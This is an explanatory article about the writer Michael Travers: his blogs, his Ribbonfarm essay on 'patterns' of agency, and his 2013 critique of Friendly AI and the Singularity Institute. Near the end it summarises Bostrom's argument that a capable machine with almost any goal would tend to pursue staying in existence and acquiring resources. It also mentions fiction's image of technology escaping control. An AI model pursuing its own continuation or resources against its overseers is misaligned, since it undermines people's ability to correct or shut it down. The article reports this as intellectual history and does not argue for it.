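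The same note mentions Hyperphor, where he collected his "random hacks". He had also put other code online, including mtlisp, WuWei and his version of BioBike. The bibliography page *Michael Travers* lists at least 12 papers, the latest from 2013. His jobs after Collaborative Drug Discovery remain unconfirmed.

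## The Omniorthogonal blog and the rationalist and Singularitarian circles

By the time he worked at Collaborative Drug Discovery, Travers also had a blog, Omniorthogonal, where he wrote on "diverse topics", according to his author note of November 2012. He told a reader that month that he wrestled with religion "quite a bit" there, which suggests that the blog was already well established. Its starting date is unconfirmed. The author note is the earliest dated mention of the blog, and the earliest dated comments under the name mtraven come from the same week.

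He later gave up the blog. In an undated notice above the old posts, he told readers he was moving to "a newer, more experimental hypertext form of writing". He had been interested in hypertext since at least his 1989 conference paper. It is unconfirmed whether he still adds to the new site in 2026.

### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the Singularity

The rationalists began as readers of the blog Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum, its main writers when it started in November 2006 were Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well and acting effectively, and used his earlier posts as its first material. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces the rationalists' style of writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias.

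Many of the same people were interested in the Singularity, the point at which machines would surpass human intelligence. Singularitarians expected this to happen and wanted to bring it about or steer it. A common argument was that a computer able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make the next one, so progress might become very fast. They disagreed about how fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long argument on the subject, in which "foom" means a sudden leap in a machine's abilities.

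Travers's first contact with either group is undated. He may have met some of these writers on Unqualified Reservations, the blog of Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and had been a frequent commenter on Overcoming Bias. But the blog's archive omits the original comments, including any by Travers, at Yarvin's request. The earliest datable exchanges took place in the comments on a guest essay Travers wrote for Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao's blog.

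### Patterns of Refactored Agency

Travers opened the essay with the old question of how choice, morality or a self could exist if brains and bodies are machinery that obeys the laws of physics. He described himself as a scientifically trained person who had worked "on the margins of artificial intelligence" and had always struggled to reconcile this picture with ordinary life. He thought most scientists live with the inconsistency, working as materialists in the lab but treating people as more than machines everywhere else.

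Travers defined agency as "the quality of being capable of taking action". An agent also has goals and generally acts to reach them, so it must be at least slightly rational and somewhat independent. None of this has an obvious place in physics. Travers borrowed a line from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, that in physics there are "only happenings, no doings". He declined to settle whether people or machines really have agency, and treated it as an indispensable way of talking about phenomena. In his thesis he had treated parts of programs as if they were alive, and here he did the same with countries, genes and potato chips.

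Ordinary grammar already does some of this. "The bank foreclosed on my house" makes a bank an agent, just like a person. People are also less unified than they feel. Travers cited experiments in which voluntary actions seem to start before the person is aware of them, and the number of people who confess to crimes they did not commit. (The confessions are weaker evidence, because many result from pressure rather than a mistaken belief about what one did.) He concluded that a person is a bundle of fairly anarchic behaviours, held together by the stories people tell about their actions before and after they act.

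Travers wanted to "refactor" everyday ideas about who causes things to happen, much as programmers reorganise code without changing what it does. He collected nine ways of moving agency around and called them patterns, a term that a movement in software design had borrowed from the architect Christopher Alexander. He had "a lot of quarrels" with that movement but liked its way of writing. For most patterns, he described a practical use and the "pathologies" that might follow from overuse.

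Splitting means treating one agent as several. Travers's main source was Minsky's Society of Mind, but he also cited Freud, Tinbergen's drive centres and St Paul, who blamed his misdeeds on the sin that lived in him. People already say that part of them wants something else, so Travers thought they might as well learn to do it well, by naming their different selves and keeping track of them. He worried that this could make a person less integrated.

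The opposite pattern, clumping, is treating a group as a single agent. Travers had heard a radio report that Pakistan was "becoming our enemy", which seemed stranger the more he thought about it. A country contains many factions, and a change in its attitude probably means that one faction has started to dominate another. Yet the more people talk of a country as having one opinion, the more accurate the description becomes, with horrifying results in a war. Everyone clumps by habit, so he advised undoing it. When Microsoft seems to have an opinion, for example, he suggested asking which people inside it hold that opinion and whether the company's actions serve them. He also cited the "Iron Law of Institutions", under which people inside an institution will protect their own rank at the expense of its success. He added that conspiracy theorists see a coordinated group where there is none.

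Crosscutting introduces new agents that are neither parts of a person nor collections of people, and Richard Dawkins's selfish genes are the clearest example. A gene in this sense is a pattern that persists across generations, so it is larger than any individual who carries it, but each individual is the product of many thousands of genes. The genes' interests can conflict with one another's and with the individual's. Travers also counted Marx's class consciousness as crosscutting, and warned that anyone who offers a secret explanation of how the world works may become a crackpot or overstate the theory's scientific rigour.

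Some of the patterns concern control more than boundaries. In inversion, the object of a sentence becomes the agent, so potato chips act on the person eating them. Travers wrote that the essay sometimes seemed to be using him. He tried to express this by printing "writing" backwards and then upside down, but admitted that the results were unreadable. Externalization is a milder version, in which people let a calendar or a to-do list determine what they do next. This spares them some decisions, but a list shared by a group is harder to ignore than a private one and can become oppressive.

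Travers took an "acephalous", or headless, view that does not focus on leaders. He claimed that presidents do not run their countries and generals do not run their armies, because people at every level act for their own reasons. His examples included ant colonies, which he had simulated in *Agar*, and the Occupy protests of the previous year. He admitted that most social structures rely on leaders and that Occupy had found it hard to coordinate without them.

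The pattern closest to the Singularitarians' concerns is pervasiveness, which spreads agency through the whole universe or a large part of it. Travers compared Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, which gave technology one overall direction, with the sociologist Bruno Latour's "Parliament of Things", which has many separate desires. Mystics and drug users often report a similar sense of pervasive agency, and value the experience whether or not it is a delusion. Travers wrote that people become frightened when this agency seems inhuman or cut off from human values. He called the idea of technology as a single hostile force that escapes control a "hoary cliche" because science fiction had used it so often, as in *The Matrix* or with Skynet in the *Terminator* films. This criticism is about overuse and does not bear on whether such a thing could happen.

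Elimination removes agents from the description, as macroeconomists do when they model an economy without following individual choices. Travers saw some value in this, since it is harder to stay morally outraged at a mechanism. But he found it "manifestly silly" as a complete philosophy, because it denies the existence of minds and selves, which he considered "quite obviously real".

Religion places agency in supernatural beings. Travers cited the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who traced this to an evolved tendency to see agents where there are none, and Gregory Bateson, who suggested that gods help people correct for their short-sighted pursuit of goals. Travers, who had grown up as a "hardcore materialist/skeptic", found it useful to ask himself what he would pray for if there were a god. He conceded that believers might call this cheating.

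He also described one use he had tried himself. When a website or a snack distracted him from work, he imagined it as an agent that wanted his attention, and found this made it easier to "politely but firmly" turn down. He said this worked because people have plenty of practice at resisting other people. This is plausible and would be easy to test, but he offered only his own experience as evidence.

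The essay's rejection of elimination is in some tension with its conclusion that agency is "a type of semifiction". If selves are obviously real, it is not clear why their ability to act should be half invented. Travers came closer to resolving this in his replies to readers.

### Replies on Ribbonfarm

Rao responded on 29 November 2012 with 13 numbered comments. He proposed that within any model of a system, the basic agency lies wherever the random numbers come from. An agent's personality would then be whatever turns that randomness into a recognisable pattern of behaviour. Travers replied as mtraven the next day that he doubted randomness could explain free will. In his view, a creature at the mercy of chance is "just as un-agenty" as one whose every move is determined, an argument he credited to Minsky. He preferred the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, which in his rough summary is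 that there is no free will in any deep metaphysical sense, but the way people represent themselves and the world produces something that feels like it.

Travers thought that agency depends on complexity, and that a system becomes an agent when it is complicated enough that outside observers have to model it as one. He then wondered whether this differed much from Rao's view, since a system that observers cannot predict may look random to them. A reader called Kay, arguing from existentialism, agreed with Travers that free will could not consist of flipping unpredictably between alternatives. Kay thought it lay in a person's ability to stand back from the whole world, including their own character, and reject it. Another reader, Alexander Boland, still had a hunch that entropy had something to do with agency.

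Rao also called crosscutting a "miscellaneous drawer" and suggested several patterns that Travers might take out of it, such as turning heroes into villains or dividing a police team into a good cop and a bad cop. Travers accepted that the category might be "a bit miscellaneous" but kept it because selfish genes did not fit anywhere else. When Rao advised him to separate practical uses of the word agency from metaphysical ones, Travers answered that he was deliberately ignoring the metaphysics and was content to leave theists and atheists to their "tedious arguments".

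He was firmer about the history of AI. Rao had matched each of the field's three founding centres to a school of psychology, pairing Minsky's MIT with behaviourism, which studied behaviour without reference to inner mental states. Travers objected that AI had been a reaction against behaviourism, and that Minsky owed more to Piaget, whose ideas had reached him through Papert.

He added that while he was at MIT, Rodney Brooks was developing the subsumption architecture, which controls robots through layers of simple behaviours, with higher layers able to override lower ones. Minsky "absolutely hated it" and thought it a disastrous direction for research. Travers tried a couple of times to reconcile the two theories, and the people behind them, without success. He was well placed to try, since Minsky had supervised *Agar*, whose ants worked much as Brooks's robots did. Travers also recalled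 a graduate school paper in which he had tried to add a theory of emotions to agents of this kind.

A reader called wirrbeltier, who was starting out in neuroscience, suggested that the patterns might work because people are very good at thinking about social relations, and turning a problem into one about agents lets them apply that skill. Travers agreed and cited the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many more succeed when they have to catch someone breaking a social rule, such as a minimum drinking age. Psychologists disagree about the reason, so the experiment fits wirrbeltier's explanation without proving it. Travers added that, conversely, some problems that people usually describe in terms of agents might become solvable once the agents are removed.

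### An argument about Friendly AI

About three months later, on 26 February 2013, Travers wrote directly about the Singularitarians in his post *Hostile AI*. It grew out of a Facebook discussion he had joined, in which someone writing a school paper asked what was wrong with the idea of "Friendly Artificial Intelligence". Travers called the term a buzzword of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year.

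He wrote that the institute's people believed "in their heart of hearts" that AI of incomprehensible power was just around the corner, and saw it as their job to keep its interests roughly in line with those of humans. He thought there were "about three major things wrong with this". The post's full title, *Hostile AI: You're soaking in it!*, borrows a line from old Palmolive advertisements in which a manicurist tells a customer that her fingers are resting in dish soap. The joke implies that hostile AI is already all around us, and he may have been thinking of corporations, since he had discussed them on Ribbonfarm as agents and had asked whether such groups serve the people in them.

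No direct reply from the institute to Travers is documented, but its staff did answer other critics. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique from 2012, reports that the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had read a draft. It quotes him as conceding that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. He and Yudkowsky posted longer responses that year.

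The philosopher Nick Bostrom had meanwhile argued that a very capable machine could come into conflict with people without wishing them harm. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

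Travers held that observers have to treat a sufficiently complicated system as an agent, whatever the truth about its inner life. This view does not rule out Bostrom's argument, which needs little more than a machine that reliably acts as if it had goals. The argument does not settle how soon anyone could build such a machine, and Travers mocked the Singularitarians most openly for their beliefs about that timing.
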